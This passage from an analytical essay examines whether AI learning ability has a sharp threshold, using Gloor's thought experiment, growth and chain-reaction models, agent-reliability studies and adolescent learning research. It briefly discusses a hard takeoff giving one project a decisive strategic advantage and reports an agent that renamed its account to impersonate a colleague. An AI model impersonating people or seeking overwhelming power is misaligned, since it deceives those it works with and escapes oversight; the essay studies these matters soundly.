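Nobody can test this by uploading children, but changing the story clarifies what each side expects. In the table, "step" means that a small gain in maturity, somewhere between 12 and 19, takes a group from achieving almost nothing to a great deal, while "slope" means that each gain in maturity helps by roughly the same amount.

| Change | If there is a step | If there is a slope |
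|---|---|---|
| A group at every age from 13 to 18 | Younger groups achieve almost nothing, older ones do nearly as well as the 19-year-olds, and hardly any fall in between | Each group does somewhat better than the one a year younger |
| A good curriculum for the 12-year-olds | They stall when the curriculum ends, unless it has carried them past the threshold | The better and longer the curriculum, the more they achieve |
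| One 19-year-old managing many 12-year-olds | The group does very well if only the planner needs the skill, and badly if every member does | The group does better than 12-year-olds alone and worse than a full group of 19-year-olds |
| One copy instead of many | A lone 19-year-old still far outdoes a lone 12-year-old, unless the step comes from division of labour | Both achieve less, and the older copy stays moderately ahead |
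| 10,000 years instead of 1,000 | The 12-year-olds gain almost nothing from the extra time | The 12-year-olds get further, and may match what the 19-year-olds did in 1,000 years |

Testing every age is the most direct approach, but one run at each age would reveal little, since even the 19-year-olds may usually fail. Someone would have to run each group many times and compare how often it succeeded. Groups a year apart would also be too far apart to distinguish a step from a steep slope. A rise of 90 points between the ages of 15 and 16 looks like a step in yearly results, but testing a group for every month of age could show a rise of 7.5 points a month. A true step would stay the same size however closely the ages were spaced. It would also be worth testing copies older than 19, because Hanson expects most uploaded workers to be near their peak productivity, which he expects at age 50 or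 later.

#### A curriculum or a manager

The original 12-year-olds could already use the school syllabuses, textbooks and recorded university courses on the internet. The curriculum adds only someone telling them what to study and in what order. If that help transforms their results, they had lacked the ability to make those choices themselves.

This version also raises a doubt about Gloor's assumption that the younger group fails. A 12-year-old knows that schools teach subjects in a certain order, and could decide to follow the standard curriculum through university. That takes some discipline but not much insight, and would take only a decade or so. The harder part comes afterwards, when the copies have no syllabus and must find questions that nobody has answered. An experimenter should therefore measure how fast they improve after the curriculum ends, because any steady student might do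 well during it.

The members of a group might not all need good judgment if one 19-year-old managed them, setting the goals, assigning the reading and deciding when to abandon a plan. But the manager's time would limit the size of the group. In an eight-hour day, a manager would have 48 minutes for each of ten children, but only about 29 seconds for each of 1,000. A large group would therefore need supervisors between the manager and the children. If the supervisors were also 12, they would have to make many of the judgments that the manager was supposed to make for them.

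In Kim and colleagues' experiments, central coordination did seem to limit mistakes. By the researchers' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. But error growth did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for the teams' efficiency and coordination overhead. A good manager might catch many of the children's mistakes without making the group much more productive.

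Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about a more extreme case, in which a capable system consists of many weaker minds that each work for a single day. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. He also asked how minds that could master only algebra in their day could together invent a training method for neural networks that depends on calculus. He could see them doing it only by following the steps of a program that none of them understood.

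Christiano expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Gloor's 12-year-olds are much better placed than Yudkowsky's one-day workers, because they have centuries to learn calculus. But if some discoveries require one mind to understand the whole problem, the manager has to be that mind, and the children can save the manager only part of the work.

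#### One copy, or ten times as long

A single copy could not read the entire internet. Reading one word per second without sleep, it would get through about 32 billion words in 1,000 years. It would take more than 300 such copies to read the 10 trillion tokens from the discussion of Pope's essay, and each would read only a small part. But 32 billion words is equivalent to more than 300,000 long books, which is plenty to master several fields. A lone copy would therefore be limited more by how well it chose its reading than by how much it could read.

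A lone copy would also avoid the difficulties of working together. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) found that when AI agents debated in ordinary text, the most efficient number of agents was one, whether or not they tended to make the same mistakes. More structured communication supported groups of five to ten. Across all the tasks and team designs that Kim and colleagues tried, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent with the same amount of computing. Large gains on some tasks cancelled large losses on others. Gloor's copies have an advantage those teams lacked, because each new copy adds another 1,000 years of thinking time. If a lone 19-year-old did almost as well as the group, division of labour would not be essential to the step, and flexible planning would be a more likely explanation.

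Giving the copies 10,000 years tests whether time can make up for a lack of skill. Yudkowsky described a program for the board game Go that plays somewhat better when it computes longer, but only up to a point. Without an outside measure of its play, it can rely only on its own evaluation, which extra time cannot correct. The 12-year-olds would be in the same position if nothing ever showed them that their ideas were poor.

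Beaumaster and Schrater observed something similar on a small scale. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much text while thinking about each answer, but it was no more accurate about the players it had evidence on, and its copies still made the same mistakes as one another. This is weak evidence about a millennium of study, because the model was rereading the same few hints, while the children would have a vast library.

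If the 12-year-olds keep learning at any constant rate, even a very slow one, they will learn ten times as much in ten times as long. The extra 9,000 years are almost worthless only if their progress nearly stops, perhaps because they forget old material as fast as they learn new material, or because each generation of ideas adds as many errors as it removes.

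## How gradual improvement can give an abrupt result

Whether the copies' results would rise abruptly or gradually depends on how their learning affects their ability to learn more. Four simple models illustrate what different kinds of feedback can do. Their numbers are invented, and Gloor did not propose any of them.

Suppose a learner's final result depends on some starting quality, such as its judgment. The result has a true step if two learners on either side of a threshold end up far apart, however close they started. It has a steep slope if the gap between their results shrinks towards zero as their starting points get closer.

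### Compound growth

In the simplest model, knowledge grows by a fixed percentage each year. Two learners start with the same amount and study for 1,000 years, one gaining 2% a year and the other 3%. If growth compounds continuously, the slower learner ends with e²⁰, or about 485 million, times its original knowledge. The faster one ends with e³⁰, or about 11 trillion, times as much as it started with, which is about 22,000 times the slower learner's total. (If growth compounds once a year, the ratio is about 17,000.)

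Every extra tenth of a percentage point in the growth rate multiplies the final amount by about 2.7 throughout the range, so there is no threshold between 2% and 3%. On an ordinary graph, the results still seem to jump just below 3%, because a learner growing at 2.5% ends with less than 1% of what the 3% learner has. If the graph continued to 4%, the jump would appear just below 4% instead, and the 3% learner would look like a failure too.

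This is roughly what happens in Gloor's story of the two fifth-graders, where a small early advantage becomes enormous without any abrupt change in how either child learns. The only threshold that separates two types of learners is a growth rate of zero. Learners above it accumulate knowledge for as long as they study, while those below it forget faster than they learn.

### Ideas that lead to more ideas

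A more interesting dividing line appears if each useful idea leads, on average, to R further useful ideas, each of those leads to R more, and so on. Starting from one idea, which counts as the first generation, the average total after n generations is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ⁻¹ = (Rⁿ − 1) / (R − 1)

or simply n if R is exactly 1. When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the total can never exceed 1 / (1 − R). When R is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

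| R | Total after 200 generations | Total with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 87 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 181 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | No limit |
| 1.001 | 221 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 632 | No limit |
| 1.05 | 346,000 | No limit |

With unlimited time, the outcome changes abruptly at R = 1. Just below it, the average number of new ideas per generation shrinks toward zero, and just above it, that number grows without limit. But after 200 generations, going from R = 0.999 to 1.001 raises the total only from 181 to 221. After 20,000 generations, the same two learners have totals of about 1,000 and 480 billion. More generations make the total rise more steeply with R, but the rise is still continuous after any fixed number of them.

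These figures are averages, and luck matters a great deal when a learner starts with one idea. If the number of new ideas from each old one follows a Poisson distribution, a chain of ideas with R = 1.05 dies out about 91% of the time. A learner that starts with 100 separate ideas is almost certain to have at least one chain that survives. A large library of ideas could therefore make takeoff much more reliable for a learner that is already above the threshold.

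Turing (1950) had applied a similar model to people. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a pile of uranium. In most human minds, he suggested, an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, but in a small proportion it can produce a whole theory. He thought animal minds were clearly below the threshold, and asked whether a machine could be above it. Turing did not offer this as a convincing argument. He placed the threshold between some humans and others, whereas Gloor places it between humans and chimpanzees.

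In the model, R stays constant, which is unlikely in practice. Easy discoveries run out, so later ideas may lead to fewer new ones. If R starts at 1.05 but falls by 0.1% with each generation, the total after 200 generations is about 250 instead of 346,000. Learning to learn would have the opposite effect, because some of the ideas would make the learner better at finding ideas. If R starts at 0.95 and rises by 0.1% with each generation, the total is about 100,000 instead of 20. Small changes in R can therefore matter more than whether it starts above or below 1.

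Hanson gave a reason to doubt that a few brilliant ideas would keep R high. In a comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help with. Most help with only a few, and they lose their value when those problems no longer matter. A general method for judging evidence would be one of the rare insights that help with many problems, and Gloor's argument depends on there being enough of these to sustain the process.

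### Long plans

Small differences in reliability also have large effects on long plans. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole plan succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.004% if p is 0.99, 37% if p is 0.999, and 90% if p is 0.9999.

This looks like a cliff partly because 99% and 99.9% sound similar, although the error rate is ten times higher at 99%. The plan's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls from about 1 in 435 steps to 1 in 9,500, a 22-fold improvement. A longer plan needs lower error rates, but going from 10% to 90% still takes a 22-fold improvement, so the chance of success rises gradually for a plan of any given length.

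Noticing and repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. A learner that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of them has a 0.7% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan. If it repairs 90%, its chance is 37%, and if it repairs 99%, its chance is 90%. Repair makes much less difference on short tasks. On a ten-step task, a learner that repairs nothing succeeds 90% of the time, and one that repairs 99% of its mistakes succeeds 99.9% of the time. Someone who tested both only on short tasks might think they were about equally good, and be surprised by the difference on a long one.

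Data on AI agents partly fit this picture. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed agents' results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. He found that the results fit fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

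He also suggested that the failure rate was halving about every seven months, which would explain the trend METR had measured. At that pace, the 22-fold improvement would take about two and a half years. AI would go from almost always failing at a task to almost always succeeding, but over several generations of models.

Agents often fail even when they have the information they need to correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence that contradicted the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In an earlier study, an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

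Returning to an earlier state would alone have saved only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. To avoid that, they would have needed something like the ability that Gloor thought the older copies might have and the younger ones lack, which is to reconsider the whole approach. But Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures do not show how often agents repair mistakes in runs that succeed.

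The model also treats each step as independent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that the same step can be harder in a longer task. In four experiments with two AI models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long tasks shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read.

Mistakes can also cause other mistakes. If each unrepaired mistake leads on average to more than one new mistake, errors multiply just as ideas do when R is above 1. Some runs would then have little damage, while others would go completely wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes such a split in the outcomes of long tasks, and notes that researchers can't yet predict reliably what triggers the bad ones. So a learner studying alone for centuries would need to keep the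 rate for good ideas above 1, so that they multiply, and the rate for mistakes below 1, so that they die out.

### Two stable outcomes

The last model comes closest to a switch. Let x stand for the quality of a learner's habits of study and judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. The habits change at the rate

dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x)

If x is below a, the right-hand side is negative, so the habits worsen towards 0. If x is above a, they improve towards 1. A learner exactly at a does not change, but any small change in x starts it moving towards 0 or 1. Gloor's idea that good habits form an attractor has this structure.

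If a = 0.5, two learners that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.38 and 0.62 after 10 units of time, and at 0.03 and 0.97 after 20. With unlimited time, even learners that start at 0.4999 and 0.5001 end at opposite extremes, so there is a true step at the threshold.

Within any finite time, even this model gives only a steep slope. Habits change very slowly near the threshold, so a learner that starts close enough to it will still be close at the end. After 10 units of time, every learner that started between about 0.446 and 0.554 is still between 0.1 and 0.9. After 20 units, that range of starting points has narrowed to between about 0.4955 and 0.5045. After 40 units, it is 0.00006 wide, but it never disappears.

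The result for Gloor's copies depends heavily on how quickly habits of learning reinforce themselves. If one unit of time is a century, 1,000 years contain only 10 units, and quite a few groups could finish in the middle. If one unit is a year, the slope is so steep that no realistic experiment could distinguish it from a step. Luck would also blur the result, because a good teacher or a persuasive bad book could push a learner across the threshold.

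Gloor's claim that the skill may be on or off needs this last model, or something like it, because only the model with two stable outcomes sorts the learners themselves into two groups, with few in between. Compound growth and long plans produce huge differences without dividing learners into two types. When ideas lead to more ideas, there is a threshold at R = 1, but R can take any value, and a learner just above 1 does only slightly better than one just below it for a long time. Given enough time, that threshold could account for Gloor's more modest suggestion that learning potential rises gradually while the results of a lifetime's study jump.

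But the model with two outcomes makes the strong assumption that learners with poor judgment go backwards or get stuck as they study, perhaps because they pick up more bad ideas than they discard. Without this assumption there may be no threshold, even if good habits lead to better ones. If habits changed at the rate x(1 − x), for example, better learners would improve faster over the lower half of the scale, but every learner would eventually approach 1. One that started at 0.1 would reach the halfway point after 2.2 units of time, and one that started at 0.01 after 4.6. Gloor's attractor requires something like this assumption, which is the part of his account that most needs evidence.

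One way to look for that evidence is to help a learner temporarily. Suppose a tutor raises a learner from 0.45 to 0.55 and then leaves. If there are two stable outcomes, the learner keeps improving, whereas without the tutor it would have declined. Under compound growth, a learner given 20% more knowledge stays 20% ahead of where it would have been, but the help doesn't change whether it improves or declines.

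### How averages hide a step

Even if every learner had a true step, the average over many learners might rise gradually. Suppose 1,000 learners have sharp thresholds spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. If all the learners have a quality of 0.4, a quarter of them are above their thresholds. At 0.5 half of them are, and at 0.6 three quarters, so the average rises in a straight line.

A smooth average over many pupils or tasks cannot rule out sudden steps in individual cases. METR's data may contain an example. METR ran the same AI system several times on the same task, and Zhao reports that in 83% of cases the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this should have happened in about 60% of cases. The average chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but many individual tasks are close to all-or-nothing for a given system. The smooth curve would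 therefore hide any sudden gain in a system's ability to do a task, though these data don't show that such gains happen.

Averaging can also create a pattern that is absent from every individual case. In 2026 Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the success curves cannot establish this. Suppose the risk is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others. Agents will fail most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress will mostly be easy, and the average risk will seem to fall. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote. He also pointed out that combining people of different abilities in the human data might explain why people's success seemed to decline more slowly with task length than AI agents' success did.

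The remedy is to test the same learner on the same task many times, and to look at individual results before averaging them. This is fairly easy with an AI system, because developers can copy it exactly and restart it from the same point.

### The nuclear pile

The best-known example of a threshold in this debate is the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built from layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another atom, and it plays the same role as R does for ideas. Each chain of splitting atoms dies out if k is below 1, but the reaction keeps growing if k is above 1, and physicists then call the reactor critical.

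*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, compares two nuclear piles with nearly the same k, the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next generation. At k = 0.9994, a single neutron leads to about 1,700 in all, on average, before the chain dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and, on Yudkowsky's account, doubled its output every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings match the roughly 16,000-fold increase given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (If Anyone Builds It). Yudkowsky noted that anyone who had expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

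Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, who had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the difference in output between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 is huge. He accepted that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only an hour before. A weaker version can therefore come first and still have much less effect and leave little time to respond.

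The chain reaction shows that a small change in a system can cause a large change in what it does. It doesn't show that AI has a multiplication factor of this kind, or that the factor is near 1. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* calls the analogy inexact, because neutrons can keep splitting atoms in the same way, but a programmer can't repeatedly make the same improvement to the same line of code. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that he intended no argument by analogy and was only starting with a simple process. One reader of the 2008 post also objected that Hanson had never denied that a cycle could cause a discontinuity. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely one was in AI.

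#### Warning signs

The pile gave more warning than the contrast between 0.9994 and 1.0006 suggests. Fermi's report on the experiment, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), lists readings of neutron activity as the pile grew: 42 at layer 15, 221 at layer 29, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. Activity rose almost 300-fold over these readings, before the pile became critical, and nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54.

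Fermi could not tell from the raw readings when the pile would become critical, so he divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading. The result fell steadily from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54. Extending the curve showed that it would reach zero, the point at which the pile should become critical, at about layer 56.

A threshold can be predictable if forecasters know which quantity to measure. For a system that learns to learn, that quantity would be the average number of useful improvements that each improvement leads to, but nobody has a reliable way to count these. A forecaster with only the raw results might notice them rising faster and faster, but could not predict the point at which they would stop levelling off.

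#### Speed after the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not have to cause an explosion. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile come out after a delay. The multiplication factor of Fermi's pile was above 1 only with these neutrons included, so the pile's output grew slowly enough for people to control it. If the factor had been 1.0006 without them, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi also found that the pile changed extremely slowly near the critical point, taking about four hours to respond when one control rod was a centimetre from its critical position. Similarly, a learner near the threshold takes a long time to leave it.

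The speed of a takeoff would depend on how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much it achieves. A system that had to wait for experiments or new chip factories would grow more slowly than one that didn't, even if both had the same R.

Yudkowsky uses the factor k to describe three possible futures. If k is below 1, a self-improving AI soon runs out of gains. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly, a single system could improve itself enormously before anyone else caught up. He roughly associates the second case with Hanson, and notes that the world economy has grown exponentially for decades, which suggests that k is already slightly above 1. This weakens the comparison with the pile, because an AI that reached 1 by itself would join a world in which human researchers, helped by earlier AI, were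 already improving technology faster and faster. It would stand out only if its own improvement was much quicker than theirs.

#### A pile, a bomb and a fire

The pile's threshold and the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons are separate events, as Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful. The leap came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, and Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had improved gradually throughout that time, the improvement would have equalled about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the sharp threshold within a single pile explains very little of the jump in explosive power.

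Another reader, commenting on the 2021 exchange, pointed out that a pile has two separate quantities, the amount of uranium and the number of neutrons. Builders set the multiplication factor by adding uranium, and the number of neutrons then grows or shrinks without changing the factor. The simplest accounts of AI improving itself have only one quantity, intelligence, which produces more of itself. The reader thought fire might be a better comparison, since a fire needs enough heat to keep producing heat.

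A fire also fits Gloor's idea better than the pile does. As in the model with two stable outcomes, the result depends on the starting point. A slightly stronger flame spreads through wood where a weak one would go out, whereas extra neutrons at the start would not have made a subcritical reaction in the pile sustain itself. If learning to learn is more like a fire, developers would need to watch how good a system's habits are when it begins to direct its own study, as well as how much computing power and text they give it.

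### A steep curve seen every two months

Gloor separately argued that a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, could happen without any threshold. He imagined a graph with computing power and better algorithms along the bottom and general intelligence up the side. The usual picture of a hard takeoff has a break in this curve, after which each addition brings far more intelligence than before. Gloor asked what would happen if the curve had no break but became very steep at about the level of human researchers.

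Developers do not release a new leading system every day, and he thought doing so would be impractical even under intense competition. He supposed they release one every two months. If ability doubles once a year, each release is then about 12% better than the last. If it doubles every month, each is four times as good, and if it doubles every week, each is about 400 times as good. In the last case, two months would bring as much progress as almost nine years at the old rate of one doubling a year. The public would see a jump, while developers who tested the system daily would see gains of about 10% a day.

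More frequent tests would show whether ability jumped or rose smoothly, but the difference may matter little to a competitor. If ability doubles every week, a project that is two months ahead of another has a system about 400 times better by this measure, even if its progress was smooth.

Gloor considered whether such a lead could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. He had no strong view on how much advanced AI would favour attack over defence, but he thought it plausible that it would strongly favour attack, in which case a smaller lead would be enough. The argument also depends on the curve being so steep around the human level. He claimed only that this was plausible, citing older arguments by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

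## What studies of human learners show

Gloor's thought experiment relies on one person's memory of growing up. Psychologists have tested thousands of adolescents as they mature, and educational researchers have recorded millions of students' attempts at practice questions. These records are relevant to Gloor's ideas that something important for learning may change abruptly between ages 12 and 19, and that small early advantages grow into large ones.

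### Growing up between 12 and 19

The flexible planning Gloor had in mind resembles what psychologists call executive function, a group of abilities that includes resisting impulses, holding information in mind, switching between tasks and planning ahead. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 tasks. In one of the planning tasks, people rearrange coloured balls to match a pattern in as few moves as possible.

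Performance improved with age on 20 of the 23 measures, along much the same curve. Between 10 and 15, accuracy rose by an average of 0.14 standard deviations a year (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). It rose more slowly from 15 to 18, and by only 0.02 standard deviations a year from 18 to 20. On average, over 95% of the improvement in accuracy between 8 and 35 came before 18.

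These abilities change a great deal over the years Gloor chose, mostly early on. If the copies' success depended mainly on executive function, 16-year-olds should do almost as well as 19-year-olds, and 25-year-olds hardly any better than 19-year-olds. Planning may be an exception. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* (2015) cites an earlier review in which planning kept improving between late adolescence and early adulthood. It also cites other studies in which older adolescents did worse than younger ones on some tasks.

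Gloor's argument centres on telling good ideas from bad, which is closer to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence*, Weil, Fleming and colleagues (2013) tested 28 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 28 adults aged 19 to 41. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, decided which display contained a patch that stood out, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time, which let the researchers measure how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, separately from how well they could see.

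This ability improved with age among the adolescents (correlation 0.38), but the adults showed no significant trend. With only 28 adolescents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.66, so the study can't show whether the ability improved suddenly or gradually. Knowing whether you saw a faint pattern correctly is also very different from knowing which of two economics books to trust.

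Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021) studied something closer to Gloor's skill in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*. Among their 107 participants, adolescents followed other people's advice less often than children did, but only when the advice was misleading. *Development of Metacognition in Adolescence* (2021) also found that metacognition improved gradually from childhood to late adolescence or early adulthood, using reports from both children and parents. Some earlier studies that relied on adolescents' own reports had found no improvement with age.

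### Steps that averages can hide

These averages look gradual, but each adolescent may still change suddenly, as in the earlier example of learners with different thresholds. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues could hardly have detected such changes. About 90% of their participants came from datasets in which each person was tested only once, and the rest averaged four visits. The researchers also fitted smooth curves to the results, which would have rounded off a sharp step even if everyone had reached it at the same age. Their study is good evidence that adolescents as a group have no sudden jump at, say, 15, but weak evidence about individuals.

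*Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* (2025) followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 and found a qualitative change at about 15. From about 11 to 15, their test results fell into three groups: resisting impulses, switching between tasks, and updating information in memory. After about 15, the first two merged. This may mean that the mind reorganises itself in mid-adolescence, but the groups are based on how scores correlate across pupils, and those correlations can change without a jump in anyone's ability.

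Studies of single skills can look more closely at individuals. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* (2018) examined series of answers individual children gave while practising arithmetic. In about 30% of the addition series, every wrong answer was followed by a right one, which looks like sudden learning. But in 20% of them, every right answer was followed by a wrong one, so many of the sudden gains didn't last. Gloor's switch would have to stay on and affect how a person learns everything, a much larger change than getting a sum right.

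Averaging can also distort how quickly people seem to learn. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) cites work by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort on practice curves. An individual's curve usually fits an exponential, in which each round of practice removes the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement. The average over many learners is closer to a power law, in which that fraction keeps shrinking. The average therefore makes practice seem to lose its effect faster than it does for any one learner.

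### Whether some students learn faster

Small advantages compound only if students who are ahead learn faster, or at least learn more, than students who are behind. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) compared how fast students learned, using 27 datasets from educational software. The datasets contained 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computer science.

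Their model treats each student's progress on a skill as a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

p is the chance of a right answer on the first try, T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill, a is the starting level and b is the learning rate. a and b depend on both the student and the skill.

Students differed greatly in how much they knew at the start but much less in how fast they learned. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th needed about four. Among students who started at the same level, one at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed about eight opportunities and one at the 75th about seven. Koedinger and colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

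Two companies have since found the same pattern in their own products. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) covered over 15,000 students who used Carnegie Learning's mathematics software. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,161 users of an app in which AI writes the exercises. In the app, students at the 75th percentile of initial knowledge needed 2.8 practice opportunities to reach 80%, while those at the 25th percentile needed 12.2. Between the same percentiles of learning rate, the number ranged only from 7.0 to 8.3.

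This seems to contradict Gloor's story of the two fifth-graders, but the first child also reads more books and chooses better ones. A student who seeks out twice as many opportunities to learn will get ahead even if she gains no more from each. Her lead would then grow steadily, without the acceleration Gloor had in mind, unless what she learned led her to seek out even more opportunities.

The differences in learning rate could also matter more than they seem to. Across the 27 datasets, the typical rate was 0.09 on the model's scale, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018, or a fifth of the typical rate. With a gap of that size, the slower student needs one extra practice opportunity per skill. But in the earlier model of compound growth, a learner whose knowledge grows by 2.4% a year, a fifth faster than 2%, ends 1,000 years with about 55 times as much as one whose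 knowledge grows by 2%. The school data can't show whether learning compounds in this way. If it does, the differences that Koedinger and colleagues measured could matter a great deal to Gloor's copies.

#### Doubts about the measurement

The similarity in learning rates may also come partly from the way the software records practice. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets. Students had practised some skills a handful of times and others several hundred times, but the model fitted one straight line to each student's results, however long the record. In one dataset, the 16% of records that were longer than ten attempts supplied 80% of the data.

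Learning rates tend to look alike in long records. People improve quickly at first and then level off, so a line fitted to 300 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. Many programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners have shorter records than struggling students.

When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% in the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison. The average learning rate rose by a median of only 18%, and the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. They pointed out that both analyses are compatible with cumulative advantage, in which students start at different levels, learn at different rates, and grow further apart as both differences compound. But they did not conclude that students really learn at very different rates, because the shorter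 records have their own problems.

The app that Beauchesne and colleagues studied avoids part of this problem, because its choice of exercises depends very little on how well a student is doing. But students still decided when to stop. The typical student also practised only three small pieces of knowledge, and this kind of model pulls a student's estimate towards the average when there is little data on that student.

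Justin Skycak, who writes about mathematics education, raised a different objection in *Critique of Paper*. He pointed out that the model measures learning only from the start of practice. If one student understands a lesson straight away and another doesn't, the model records the first as having more initial knowledge, although both may have known nothing an hour earlier. This matters a great deal for Gloor's argument because his copies would learn mostly by reading, and the studies may be counting that kind of fast learning as initial knowledge.

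### Whether good students pull further ahead

Researchers have looked for compounding most often in reading. They call it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. In *Matthew Effects in Reading* (1986), the psychologist Keith Stanovich described feedback loops in which reading improves other mental abilities, which in turn make reading easier. Able readers also tend to have better surroundings for learning. This is close to Gloor's account of the first fifth-grader.

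The evidence that such loops drive readers apart is weak. *Individual differences in reading development* (Pfost, Hattie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 25 years of studies and found inconsistent results, with no strong support for a general pattern of widening gaps. *A Review of Individual Differences in Reading Development* (Scammacca, 2014), a summary of that work, notes that some children arrive at kindergarten able to read fluently while others know no letters, and that vast differences remain in later grades. Because the gaps are already large in kindergarten, large gaps in later grades don't show that they have grown.

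A 2020 paper by Neuendorf, Jansen and Kuhl, quoted by NIFDI, an American institute that promotes a method of teaching, found that high achievers in the top track of German secondary schools lost some of their lead over their schoolmates in reading and mathematics, especially in the early grades. A school that teaches everyone the same material may leave its best students little room to pull ahead, so the result is better evidence about classrooms than about what those students could have done with a free choice of books.

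It is also hard to tell whether a gap has grown. *In search of Matthew effects in reading* (Protopapas, Parrila and Simos) points out that reading tests can rank children, but a point may not represent the same amount of ability at every level. If one child goes from 10 to 20 points while another goes from 50 to 65, the gap has grown in points, but perhaps not in reading ability. Measures of AI ability have the same problem, as the two charts of AI progress showed.

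#### Vocabulary and reasoning

Some feedback between abilities does exist. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, recruited 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. People who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a correlation of 0.20), and people who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary (0.14). But people who scored high on either test at first tended to improve less on that test.

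Leaving out the gains that everyone shares, their model is roughly

change in reasoning = g₁ × vocabulary − b₁ × reasoning

change in vocabulary = g₂ × reasoning − b₂ × vocabulary

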